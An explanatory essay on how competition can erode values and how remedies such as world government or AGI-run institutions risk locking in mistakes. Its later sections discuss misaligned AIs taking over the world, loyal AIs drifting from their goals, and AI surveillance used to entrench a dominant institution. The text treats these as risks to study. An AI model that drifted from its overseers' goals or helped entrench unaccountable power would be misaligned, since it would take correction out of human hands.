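# How to stop competition from eroding values without locking in the wrong ones

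## The two dangers and the questions to ask of any remedy

Value erosion is the lasting loss of something people care about because competitors who give it up gain an advantage. Most of the writing about it concerns technologies that do not exist yet, but the standard example is the adoption of farming. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives roughly this account. Farming produces more food from a piece of land than foraging does, so farming societies could support more people than bands of hunter-gatherers. As populations grew, the two kinds of society fought over land, and the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. Foragers moved away, died, or took up farming. After some thousands of years, nearly everyone on Earth lived as a farmer.

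The early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the foragers they displaced. The popular science writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. Stone-age people had no way to put the question to the whole species. He grants that no early farmer left a memoir explaining the decision, and he offers the story as a plausible big-picture account. That is enough reason to worry that a change of that size could happen without anyone deciding on it, and against the interests of the people living through it.

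The harm that farming did is not enough to show that someone should have stopped it. If an imaginary council of foragers had been able to ban farming everywhere and for good, it would have spared hundreds of generations a good deal of hunger and disease. But it would also have ruled out everything that later grew out of farming, including the literacy and long lives that most people now enjoy, and the council could not have known this. Such a ban illustrates the second danger, lock-in, which is a state in which some values, rules or rulers are very likely to persist for an extremely long time. A remedy, meaning any arrangement proposed to stop or limit value erosion, has to address that erosion without causing lock-in.

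### Terms

Selection pressure drives the first danger. An 80,000 Hours interview with Allan Dafoe, a social scientist now at Google DeepMind, describes how once one group gains an advantage, the others come under pressure to adopt whatever gave it that advantage or lose their resources to the fitter group. This can happen even if nobody wants the result. If a firm can undercut its rivals because it spies on its customers, the rivals come under pressure to spy too, even if every firm in the market would rather have left privacy alone.

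The term "value erosion" is Dafoe's. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) first observed that developers racing to build advanced AI have a reason to cut corners on safety. He then argued more generally that wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice that value. He suggested that privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly may already be under this pressure. In the long run, he thought, competition could fill the world with countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. Leaving competition alone therefore does not protect against lock-in. Assadi similarly argues that if technology ever stops changing, whatever practices are winning at that moment could go on winning indefinitely.

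Assadi prefers the more neutral term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a world might turn out fine, but calling it "value erosion" adds the judgement that something was lost.

A worldwide dictatorship whose rulers never aged and never lost control of their police would be an example of lock-in. Surviving for two centuries is not enough to make a constitution one. John Adams wrote in 1787 that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and under lock-in a forecast like that would be very likely to be right.

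Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, could worsen both dangers. Digital minds that anyone can copy and edit would evolve far faster than human societies do, so competition would erode values faster. But if a society gave AGI systems fixed goals and put them in charge of enforcing its laws, its values might stop changing altogether.

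A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else.

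World government is a narrower idea. Assadi defines it by taking the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state, the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force in its territory, and removing the territorial limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which polices the spread of nuclear weapons, is not a world government or a piece of one, because it can withhold help from a country that breaks the rules but cannot use force against it. Under Bostrom's definition, a world government confined to Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

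The long reflection is a proposed long, safe period for working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. For example, a civilisation that has secured itself against war and plague might delay settling other galaxies for some centuries while it debates what should go there. The proposal assumes that competition has already stopped, or at least slowed, since otherwise whoever skips the reflection reaches the galaxies first.

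### Where the worry came from

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models interstellar colonisation in which nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed star systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists land, grow, and send out more ships. If those at the very front could keep increasing their numbers while holding their position, some of them could give up a little of that growth for speed and become the new front. This continues until the leaders are travelling at the highest average speed they can sustain and barely replacing themselves, with an average of one surviving ship out of all those launched from each system. By then, what the first colonists wanted no longer matters at the frontier. Hanson (2008) later allowed that this outcome could be avoided, because whether the rapacious or the restrained come to dominate depends on how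 strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

Bostrom (2004) raised both dangers in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He described two futures, one in which minds lose consciousness and one in which they lose everything but work, and argued that if competition leads there by default, only a singleton could prevent it. He also warned that a singleton might raise the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent.

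Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after an ancient god of child sacrifice, brought the idea to a much wider readership. In the passage that *Notes From Moloch* excerpts, one competitor finds that it can get ahead by sacrificing a value that all the competitors share. The others must do the same or be replaced, and everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without the value. Alexander considered authoritarian rule as an escape and concluded that an authoritarian society would probably lose to unconstrained foreign ones. He hoped for a "Gardener", a power that would optimise for human values, which is very like a good singleton.

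Dafoe named the loss in a 2020 essay. Assadi then identified three things that might prevent it: a world government; strong multilateral coordination, in which several independent powers agree to limits and enforce them on one another; and a strong defensive advantage, in which resources are so much easier to hold than to seize that less competitive groups survive. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished competition that every participant would be glad to end from competition that some participants like as it is.

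### Is the first danger real?

Modern life does not look much like a war of all against all. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks comes at some cost to their economies, yet no more efficient rival has taken them over as a result. He attributes this to two conditions that have eased competitive pressure but may not last. First, economies have for some time grown faster than populations, which leaves people a surplus to spend on things other than survival. Second, technology changes so quickly that the conditions favouring any one practice disappear before it can displace the others. If growth and invention level off, the pressure could return. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that population would grow until it used up the surplus, which Assadi calls an open question in the Hear This Idea interview.

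He also offers a way to turn one's own beliefs into a minimum estimate. If an unchosen future is inevitable without any of the three preventives, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong multilateral coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who put the three figures at 70, 60 and 50 per cent (numbers invented for illustration) would be committed to at least 21 per cent, assuming that humanity does not first die out or lose power to uncontrolled AI. The 21 per cent is a minimum because a world government could exist and still fail to use its powers for this purpose. The calculation assumes that there is no fourth way out, and Assadi's only support for that is that it is difficult to see one. Still, a person would have to be very confident that at least one of the three will arrive to bring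 the number near zero, and it is hard to see what would justify that confidence.

### Why a cure can do the same kind of harm

A remedy has to reach every serious competitor, because any competitor it missed would grow at the expense of the rest. Bostrom argues in his 2004 paper that a country can hold off selection inside its borders by subsidising worthwhile but unproductive ways of living, but that it then loses ground to countries that don't subsidise them. The remedy also has to last. Assadi notes that a world government that held for a million years and then broke up into rival states would have covered only a tiny fraction of the time in which the Earth can still support life. Finally, the remedy has to prevent new rivals from emerging from within.

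In his 2005 note, Bostrom lists the ways the world now deals with bad governments. Other states overtake or invade a stagnant one, its people emigrate, foreign technology seeps in, and reformers can point to more successful societies. All of these depend on there being other societies outside the badly governed one. A remedy that leaves no outside societies would end selection between societies, along with the correction that used to come from abroad.

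So whatever is strong enough to stop selection may also be strong enough to make an error permanent, or to serve whoever controls it. This isn't certain. Bostrom thinks a singleton could leave most of life alone, and that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it as insurance. But that variety would last only as long as the singleton allowed it, and a singleton that had gone bad could end it, whereas a stagnant state has no such power over its neighbours.

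The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. Assadi measures the tractability of value erosion as the risk if nobody tries to prevent it minus the risk if somebody does, and he suspects the difference is low. People who think competition, rather than anyone's decisions, shapes history have the most reason to fear it, but they should also be the least hopeful that a decision could stop it. If the benefit is that modest, a small increase in the risk of global tyranny would cancel it.

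### Five questions

This doesn't rule out all remedies, but it means that anyone judging one needs to ask more than whether it would work.

1. Does it stop the kind of competition at work? States, firms, digital minds and space colonists can all compete values away, and an arrangement that restrains one of these may not touch the others. A treaty between governments does little about selection among companies that the treaty never mentions. Nor does a remedy have to end competition in general. Assadi sets aside contests that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections and ordinary markets within a society that has chosen to have them.

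2. Can it be reached without a seizure of power? Bostrom warns that building a singleton by force, in a world where the opponents also have significant power, could be very costly. He adds that in some situations trying to prevent one could be costly too. An arrangement may look admirable once it is in place and still have no peaceful route to it.

3. Could a mistake be found and reversed? These are separate abilities. Finding a mistake takes people who are free to look and something to compare the present state of affairs with; reversing it takes the power to act on what they find. Some proposed tools make this harder than it first appears. Assadi suggests that if AGI systems drifted away from their original goals, someone might reset them to an earlier state. The same reset would wipe out a change that was really an improvement.

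4. Who could capture it? Reliable lie detection, if anyone ever invents it, is a good test case. Assadi lists it among the things that might help rival leaders trust one another enough to make a bargain. Bostrom lists it among the surveillance technologies that might help a singleton to form, and surveillance among those that might let one put down internal challenges forever. The machine is the same in both cases, so the answer depends on who operates it and who can take it away from them.

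5. What does a failed attempt leave behind? The League of Nations failed, and its members were able to try again with the United Nations in 1945. Other failures would be harder to walk away from. A bid for world control that stalls halfway could leave an arms race worse than the one it was meant to end. An agreement that collapses could leave the powers that kept to it weaker than the ones that cheated, and a monitoring system built to enforce a treaty might well outlive the treaty.

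## Working out what competition would destroy

One of the two futures that Bostrom described in 2004 begins with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain finely enough to run the same mind on a computer. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more of the others, so they earn more, and the standard spreads. An upload that does its accounts a few times a year finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module than to run its own. It then rents a language module, and eventually hands its personal decisions to an executive module that scans its goals and manages its property. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking can continue to do so, but they are less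 efficient, and the ones that rent gradually outcompete them.

This may end with no whole minds left, only arrangements of modules that are no more conscious than a corporation is. Such a society could be far richer and cleverer than today's, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. Bostrom objects that none of these machines would be conscious. He doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks a conscious mind matters as much on silicon as on neurons.

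In Bostrom's other future, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but lose everything they would do for its own sake, including humour, love, games, art, friendship and sport. Liking these things helped people's ancestors to survive and have children, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that it will keep helping. In the future, the most successful workers might be those who do endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

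Neither future follows from competition alone. The fitness landscape, meaning how an agent's traits affect how fast it multiplies, also has to favor giving these things up, and Bostrom says there is no strong reason to assume either that it will or that it won't. An arithmetic module may work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both may need a matching executive. In that case the most efficient bundle might be about the size of a human mind. But human-type minds may be the best design only for minds built from neurons, which can't copy a module at will or send large amounts of data to another brain.

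Play and art might also survive as signals of fitness, though Bostrom doubts that this would save much. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health, and jokes and poetry may be similar signs in people. But uploads copy themselves and don't need to court mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly with fewer resources than a display would take. Many displays that use up resources also have no value in themselves. For example, chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

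Present-day habits are poor evidence of what competition would favour, because human desires no longer closely match what would maximise reproduction. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks often, but hardly any men do. Uploads could close this gap very quickly, since a copy is an adult from the start and a population of them could double in days, faster than any economy grows. Even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially (roughly with the square of time, on Bostrom's figure), while copying is exponential. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until most uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves.

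Competition could end most human work without destroying human values. Carlsmith separates the two with the example of parents who hire a security guard. The guard does the work, and the parents' care for their children directs it. He thinks biological humans will eventually be hopeless competitors at almost every kind of work. Their values could still compete if capable AIs earned money, bargained and fought on their behalf. A remedy for value erosion therefore has to deal with whatever would make good values lose even when their holders can hire the best labour available, but it doesn't have to keep people employed.

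### Races that everyone would like to stop

Carlsmith thinks writers on this subject, including Alexander in his essay on Moloch, have treated two problems with different solutions as one. One is negative-sum competition, in which every participant ends up worse off than they would have been under an agreement available to them. Suppose two countries, A and B, each have an income of 100 and can spend either 10 or 40 of it on weapons. If one outspends the other, it extorts 50 from the weaker side. The table shows what each has left for everything except weapons. The numbers are invented for illustration.

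| | B spends 10 | B spends 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends 10** | A has 90, B has 90 | A has 40, B has 110 |
| **A spends 40** | A has 110, B has 40 | A has 60, B has 60 |

Whatever B does, A is better off spending 40. It gets 110 instead of 90 if B spends 10, and 60 instead of 40 if B spends 40. B is in the same position, so both spend 40 and end up with 60, when they could have had 90 each by spending 10. The arms race leaves each of them 30 worse off, so each would pay up to 30 for an arrangement that reliably stopped it. If inspectors and penalties cost each side 5, both would still be 25 better off than in the race.

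Bostrom describes a less dramatic case of the same kind. A million people might all want the far future to contain beings who enjoy their lives. Each knows that one person's contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and the beings disappear. Everyone would have been happier if they had all paid into a common fund.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about cases like these, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to keep and check. Getting rivals to trust an agreement may be very hard, but they all want one.

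### Rivals who like the race

If B instead cared only about the size of its arsenal, it would have no reason to sign, since the race would give it 40 worth of weapons and the treaty only 10. A couldn't buy B off either, because B would spend the money on weapons.

This version of B has power-maximising values, which treat growth and control of resources as ends in themselves. Carlsmith calls the holders of such values "locusts", though he came to regret the word because it makes them sound like pests. In his example of a race to settle the universe, a locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn most of it to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for some purpose, even making paperclips, would consider this a waste and gladly agree with rivals not to do it, but the locust doesn't consider it a waste. Carlsmith compares showing restraint in the hope that a locust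 will do the same to trying to cooperate with a leopard.

Whether good values carry a disadvantage of this kind depends on whether the strategy-stealing assumption holds. This assumption, which Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. For example, someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips both need resources first. The altruist can fight, trade and save exactly as the paperclip-maker does, and needs to act differently only when deciding what to build in the end. If the assumption held against every rival, the remaining problem would mostly be waste, which agreements could in principle deal with.

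Carlsmith lists several ways it could fail. His general answer is to prevent or constrain the competition, but some of these failures seem to allow a milder remedy. Good agents may refuse to lie, or the most competitive political system may be a tyranny that they couldn't bear to run. A rival who uses such methods only because they work can agree to give them up as long as everyone else does, so a well-enforced treaty might be enough. Good agents may also be held back by having frail human bodies to protect, in which case it would help if defence took few resources. Some rivals may get ahead because they never stop to ask whether they are causing suffering, and would be horrified if they did. Time to think might change their behaviour, though they would have to stop competing to take it.

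Other failures are harder to prevent. A group that doesn't care what its successors value saves the resources it would take to keep their values stable. Some values may also be easier to persuade people of than others, and neither an arms treaty nor a well-defended border would do much to stop those values from spreading.

Power-maximisers can't be bargained with, and they aren't making a mistake that could be corrected, so the remaining options are to hold them off by force or to prevent them from arising or growing strong. Carlsmith's examples include banning their creation and limiting reproduction, space colonisation and military build-up. He finds these measures frightening because they amount to killing off possible successors before they get too powerful, but he still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this.

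Such agents could arise without anyone designing a power-maximiser on purpose. Carlsmith admits that he is cheating a little by picking, from all possible value systems, one that happens to beat good values. Real competition may never produce it. But he also thinks competition could move values in that direction gradually. An agent that starts to enjoy growth for its own sake may pursue it slightly harder than one that sees growth as a means, so competition could produce half-locusts long before full ones. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive now would upload, copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure if that increased their numbers.

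### How a small disadvantage adds up

The disadvantage doesn't have to be large. Suppose people who care about leisure, art and friendship hold 99 per cent of all resources. What they spend on these things makes their holdings grow one percentage point a year more slowly than those of a rival group, which holds the other 1 per cent. These figures are also illustrative. The ratio between the two holdings starts at 99 to 1 and, with continuous growth, shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.01t) over t years. The shares are equal when:

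99 × e^(−0.01t) = 1, so t = ln(99) / 0.01 ≈ 460 years

After another 460 years the two groups have swapped places, and the people who began with 99 per cent have 1 per cent.

They need not be poor. If their holdings grow at 2 per cent a year and the rival's at 3, they will have about 9,800 times their original wealth when the rival catches up. Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted. A group may lose its resources to rivals and die out, or it may survive, perhaps with no fewer members, but with an ever smaller share of the total. He considers even a shrinking share a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. But he allows that mindless agents could be beneficial if they enlarged the total enough.

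How bad the shrinking share looks depends on what people hope for. Those who mainly want their own communities to survive might see a 9,800-fold increase in wealth as a triumph. But by then the rival would be as rich as they are and still growing faster, so they would be relying on it to respect their property. Bostrom doubts they could hold it off in the long run.

The weaker group wouldn't necessarily die out in a war. Bostrom points out that the two sides would be unlikely to divide into lovers of art and maximisers of output. Coalitions would compete for allies, and if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some art lovers might secure a safe place on the winning side. He considers this a wasteful and risky way to reach something like a singleton.

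The 460-year figure depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. The shares would become equal in 46 years if the gap were ten points, and in 4,600 years if it were a tenth of a point. The figure also assumes that growth continues. If growth stopped after 200 years, the slower group would still hold about 93 per cent. To judge whether good values will survive, one therefore has to consider how much growth is still to come, as well as the size of their disadvantage and of their head start.

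The slower group could also save at the same rate as its rival until growth ends, and enjoy the proceeds afterwards. This is strategy-stealing again, and the group would have to live much as its rival does for centuries. By then it may no longer want what it was saving for. Assadi warns that competition can change what people value, so even if they later get to stop competing and choose their future, competition will already have shaped their choice. Bostrom also notes that groups that expect to lose may cut back on worthwhile activities well before anyone overruns them.

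### How likely it is

Assadi's minimum estimate of 0.21 came from multiplying three invented probabilities: 0.7 for no world government, 0.6 for no strong multilateral coordination and 0.5 for no strong defensive advantage. The second and third are conditional on the earlier preventives having failed. This matters because the failures may have a common cause. If no world government has formed because the great powers don't trust each other, their treaties will probably be weak too. The 0.6 should therefore be higher than the probability one would give to weak treaties without knowing that no world government had formed.

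Someone could dismiss the danger without being extremely confident in any single preventive. If they gave each one about a 79 per cent chance of arriving if the others failed, they would get a minimum just under 1 per cent.

The figure also counts a world government as a success once it exists, even though it might later collapse. If a world government forms in 30 per cent of futures and has an even chance of collapsing, the 0.7 becomes 0.85 and, with the other two figures unchanged, the minimum rises from 21 to about 26 per cent. A world government might also decay without collapsing. Assadi cites Hanson's suggestion that one with no competitors would "rot", as firms, legal systems and software seem to.

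A bigger weakness is the assumption that erosion is inevitable when all three are missing. Bostrom's condition matters here because the fitness landscape might reward conscious minds and enjoyable lives. Someone who sees a one-in-three chance of avoiding erosion, in that way or any other, should multiply 0.21 by two-thirds to get 0.14. The result is an ordinary estimate and no longer a minimum. Assadi also says to lower the figure to account for the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI first. A 10 per cent chance of that would reduce the original 21 per cent to about 19.

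### Whether the result would be bad

These figures measure the chance of an unchosen future, which need not be a bad one. But Assadi argues that such a future could have some value and still be a catastrophe, because the best possible futures may be many times better than merely good ones. Success in competition is at most imperfectly correlated with goodness, so competition could produce a pleasant enough world that falls enormously short of what was possible.

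Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but doubts the usual picture, in which competition leaves only valueless grey goo. Power-maximisers would have to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would be highly intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, a world full of power-maximisers would contain a great deal of consciousness. Competitors that keep adapting to each other might also produce varied and changing forms of life.

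He is less hopeful about other goods. Pleasure seems to him a harder case than consciousness. Competition can favor things that aren't especially beautiful, such as missiles. Cooperation may help competitors succeed, but kindness to the weak often doesn't. He suggests that such a world might resemble nature today, with its pluses and minuses, and also have wars. He doesn't think anyone should just let unconstrained competition happen, because it could plausibly be really terrible.

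Bostrom's outsourcers cast doubt on the hope that consciousness would survive competition. A society of rented modules could be extremely intelligent without containing a single mind that models itself as a whole. Even if the minds stay conscious, their lives could get better or worse. Assadi imagines digital minds evolving to do their jobs better, and says they might come to enjoy their work more or to be more afraid of underperforming. Either change could raise output, so competition doesn't guarantee that they would enjoy their work more.

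Carlsmith argues that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them, so the fact that firms compete by giving people what they want is less reassuring than it may seem. Two unconscious agents, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, could trade profitably with each other, but their economy would be good only in the eyes of someone who cares about satisfying any preference at all.

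Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more hopeful about what competition can produce. In a December 2025 keynote, he argued that human values came out of fierce competition. Plankton compete about as hard as any organism, in an ocean that is mostly the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. This is because of what biologists call frequency-dependent selection: when one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which holds it back.

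That explains variety, and Millidge explains values as a product of cooperation. A group that works together can beat individuals who fight each other, so evolution can favour drives that support cooperation among creatures that interact repeatedly. Affection helps them maintain alliances, anger leads them to punish cheats, and play and curiosity lead them to explore. Human societies then refined such drives into ideas like justice and duty. Millidge suggests that a large population of competing AIs might develop something recognisably similar.

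Millidge argues that this happens only under certain conditions. There must be many agents of roughly equal power who gain by trading, can communicate, and remember how others have treated them. Their ability to calculate must also be limited. A rule against stealing is useful to people who can't work out, each time, whether they would get away with it, but an AI that could work it out might have no use for the rule. Millidge accepts that advanced AIs could fail to meet several of these conditions. One might become far more powerful than the rest, or they might merge instead of trading.

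A commenter on the transcript distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful. People who are friendly only because it benefits them will turn on their allies when it no longer does. People who are friendly out of habit may take longer to notice that the benefit is gone, but they aren't real friends either. An AI with enough strategic sense could work out when to cooperate, explore or punish without caring about any of it. The commenter agreed with Millidge that a lack of competitive pressure doesn't reliably produce goodness, but added that no natural force does, including competition. Another reply compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, but which nobody cares about for their own sake. On this view, a world containing only corporations would be dead.

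A defender of the talk conceded most of this. They maintained that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but allowed that the resulting cooperation might leave humans out and might not match what people now think of as good. Human evolution is still a counterexample to the claim that competition always strips values away, but it is a weak basis for a forecast because it involved creatures of similar power. Another commenter observed that the way humans have treated other animals is not encouraging.

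Hanson is willing to accept descendants whose values differ greatly from today's. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of uploaded human minds who live near subsistence and work most of the time, and he doesn't regard it as a catastrophe. He points out that earlier generations would have found modern values strange too, and that modern people don't wish their ancestors had prevented those values. Assadi mentions responses to the book by Alexander and the economist Bryan Caplan as part of a continuing disagreement over how good such lives would be.

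Everyone who now approves of the past changes got their values from them, which weakens this appeal to history. Bostrom makes a related point about the evolution of intelligence. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would be living on one of the exceptions. Such people would see a long run of apparent progress whether or not progress was ever likely, so it gives them little reason to expect that the next change will be an improvement.

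Another reason for calm is that power-maximisers may not be able to take very much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Carlsmith's talk, estimates that doing nothing about them would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. The estimate rests on his guess that there is an 80 per cent chance that space favours defence, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can easily hold them. Distances in space are so great that an attacker would have to send much more than the defender would need to use. In the other 20 per cent of cases, he treats the loss as nearly total.

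Greenblatt thinks serious safeguards will be necessary if defence turns out not to have such an advantage, and he wants them for as long as this is uncertain. He also acknowledges that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge, in which case a good defence would take a lot of resources after all. His 80 per cent is one person's guess about technology that doesn't exist. It implies a 0.2 probability that the defensive advantage is missing. Using that instead of 0.5 would reduce the illustrative minimum from 21 per cent to 8.4 per cent.

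Defence that takes few resources also protects only what a group already holds. A power-maximiser could still reach an unclaimed galaxy first, and the same easy defence would then help it keep the galaxy. Greenblatt lists a race to launch space probes as a separate danger, because it would put anyone who wanted to stop and reflect at a disadvantage. He adds vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would spread through space and destroy everything it reached, and which someone with very few resources might be able to start. He puts the chance that this is possible at around 40 per cent. He thinks that without serious safeguards, these two dangers could destroy about as much value as power-maximisers would. Preventing vacuum decay would require policing everywhere, and restraints on a race would have to be in place before the first probes leave.

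## Working out how permanent a mistake would be

An authority that could police all of space against vacuum decay could also enforce a mistaken moral code there. The harm would depend largely on how long the mistake lasted. Even governments that meant to rule for ever have fallen or changed, which suggests that the code would too. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could remove the causes of that turnover. They think people with AGI could build institutions that would faithfully pursue almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They mostly leave open whether anyone would do it.

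They define lock-in as a large drop in the number of likely long-run outcomes. They point out that this covers both a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions and a thoughtful society that rarely changes its mind because it has already reflected so much. They also think it might be good to make some things last, such as basic human rights. So anyone judging a remedy has to estimate how likely its values are to be mistaken as well as how long the mistake would last.

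### Why governments have not lasted

Foreigners have ended or changed many regimes, and Bostrom pointed out that a world government would face no such outside pressure. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries defeated it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Japan had almost completely given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were so obviously richer and happier.

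Rulers also die, and their successors may want different things. Finnveden and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on how much this matters. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman rulers died by murder, by suicide or in battle. A cure for old age would have done little for those 43, but it would do much more for a ruler whom nobody could overthrow.

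New technology has changed values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such upheavals would stop at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which a civilisation has invented every major technology. They might stop sooner if one coalition gets far ahead and can make as many loyal AIs as it likes, because a new invention would then be unlikely to help a powerless group catch up.

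People also rebel. Many coups succeed because soldiers or police take part or stand aside. A regime's army of loyal AIs would do neither, so an uprising would have to defeat it.

### How AGI could keep values fixed

Founders have always had trouble telling later generations exactly what they meant. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology invented since their time, and they didn't write down enough for anyone to work it out. With AGI, founders could leave behind a mind to answer these questions, such as an upload of one of them or an AI that had talked through a wide range of borderline cases with them and learned how they would decide.

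Keeping that mind intact is then a problem of storage, which computers can solve by comparing copies. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a yes-or-no rule, and each copy independently has a probability of 0.01 of being wrong (an illustrative figure). A majority vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two copies are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

So the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a single copy, and with five copies about 0.001 per cent. Each further pair of copies divides the risk by about 30, so the institution could make it as small as it liked without using much storage. Whenever the copies disagreed, it could overwrite those in the minority, which would stop errors from building up over the centuries.

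The calculation fails if one event can damage all the copies at once. Storing them in data centres on different continents solves part of this problem, since no earthquake could reach them all. But voting can't detect an error that was in the original. If the founders were wrong about which beings can suffer, all three copies would contain that mistake, and the system would undo a correction made to only one of them.

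The human officials who carry out an institution's rules have ambitions of their own, but engineers might be able to build AIs that have only the institution's goals. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do this, which is the problem of AI alignment. They suspect that enough time and effort would solve it, partly because developers can test an AI in many simulated emergencies and may learn to read its thoughts. They think misaligned AIs would probably rule the world if people built ever more powerful AIs without solving it. The difficulty of alignment might therefore ruin a founder's plans, but it wouldn't leave everyone else free to change course.

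An AI that starts out loyal may change its mind as it learns about the world. Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because a perfectly preserved AI can still draw new conclusions from what it sees. To guard against it, the institution could store the original version and run a fresh copy to judge hard cases. It could brief several copies differently to see whether they agreed. It could also keep testing its working AIs as they gained experience, or reset them before they changed.

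If well-informed copies keep reaching conclusions that less-informed ones reject, they may have drifted, or they may have learned something. An institution that mainly feared drift could choose a safe compromise and never revisit the question. In the extreme, it could ban philosophy and halt technological progress. Like the resets that Assadi suggested, these methods could wipe out improvements. Finnveden and colleagues note that their argument might not hold if free inquiry would lead everyone to much the same moral conclusions. In that case, an institution could keep arbitrary values only by refusing to inquire. If the AIs were sentient, resetting and testing them in this way might itself be a moral catastrophe.

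### How much control it would take

Finnveden and colleagues argue that nobody could stop such an institution if it already had uncontested military and economic power and could make any number of loyal AIs. They call this a "dominant institution". Natural disasters wouldn't threaten it much. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity or permanently wrecking civilisation this century. AIs should face less risk than humans, because they could run on nuclear power through the dark years after an asteroid strike.

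Human opponents would be a bigger worry, and the institution could assign an AI to watch each of them all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost nearly $90,000 a year, several times the world's average income. The plan would therefore require much cheaper computing or a much richer society, and Finnveden and colleagues expect both. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of somewhere between 6 and 300 per decade, and a hundredfold drop would bring the cost below $900 a year.

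They doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It would have to prevent anyone from building weapons that could rival or destroy it, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It might have to suppress some ideas, but only if hearing them could make its AIs disloyal. People could otherwise believe and argue for whatever they liked, because they would have no way to threaten the institution. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, since a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single disastrous hack.

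Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that nobody can overthrow could still let people change its policies by voting, so its mistakes need not be permanent. Whether voters could correct a mistake would depend on what the founders had told the institution to protect.

They think their arguments about storing values and preventing disruption are solid, but they are somewhat less certain that AIs would stay loyal. They are most confident that a society could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing. Lasting a trillion years would require space travel and might lead to an encounter with aliens, though probably not for billions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable that long.

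### Other ways for a choice to last

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, accepts this argument and adds several other ways in which events this century could shape the very long run. If Stalin had been able to upload himself in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Regimes could also choose the preferences of new AIs, and perhaps of children. Their citizens would then sincerely approve of them instead of secretly hating them, so the regimes wouldn't need to spy on anyone.

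Mistaken values could become permanent even without a dictator. If each generation made sure that the next shared its moral views, it would pass on its mistakes as well. People might also learn to edit their own minds, and a religious zealot could use this to remove their own ability to doubt their faith. MacAskill thinks there might be strong social pressure to make prevailing moral views unshakeable in the same way.

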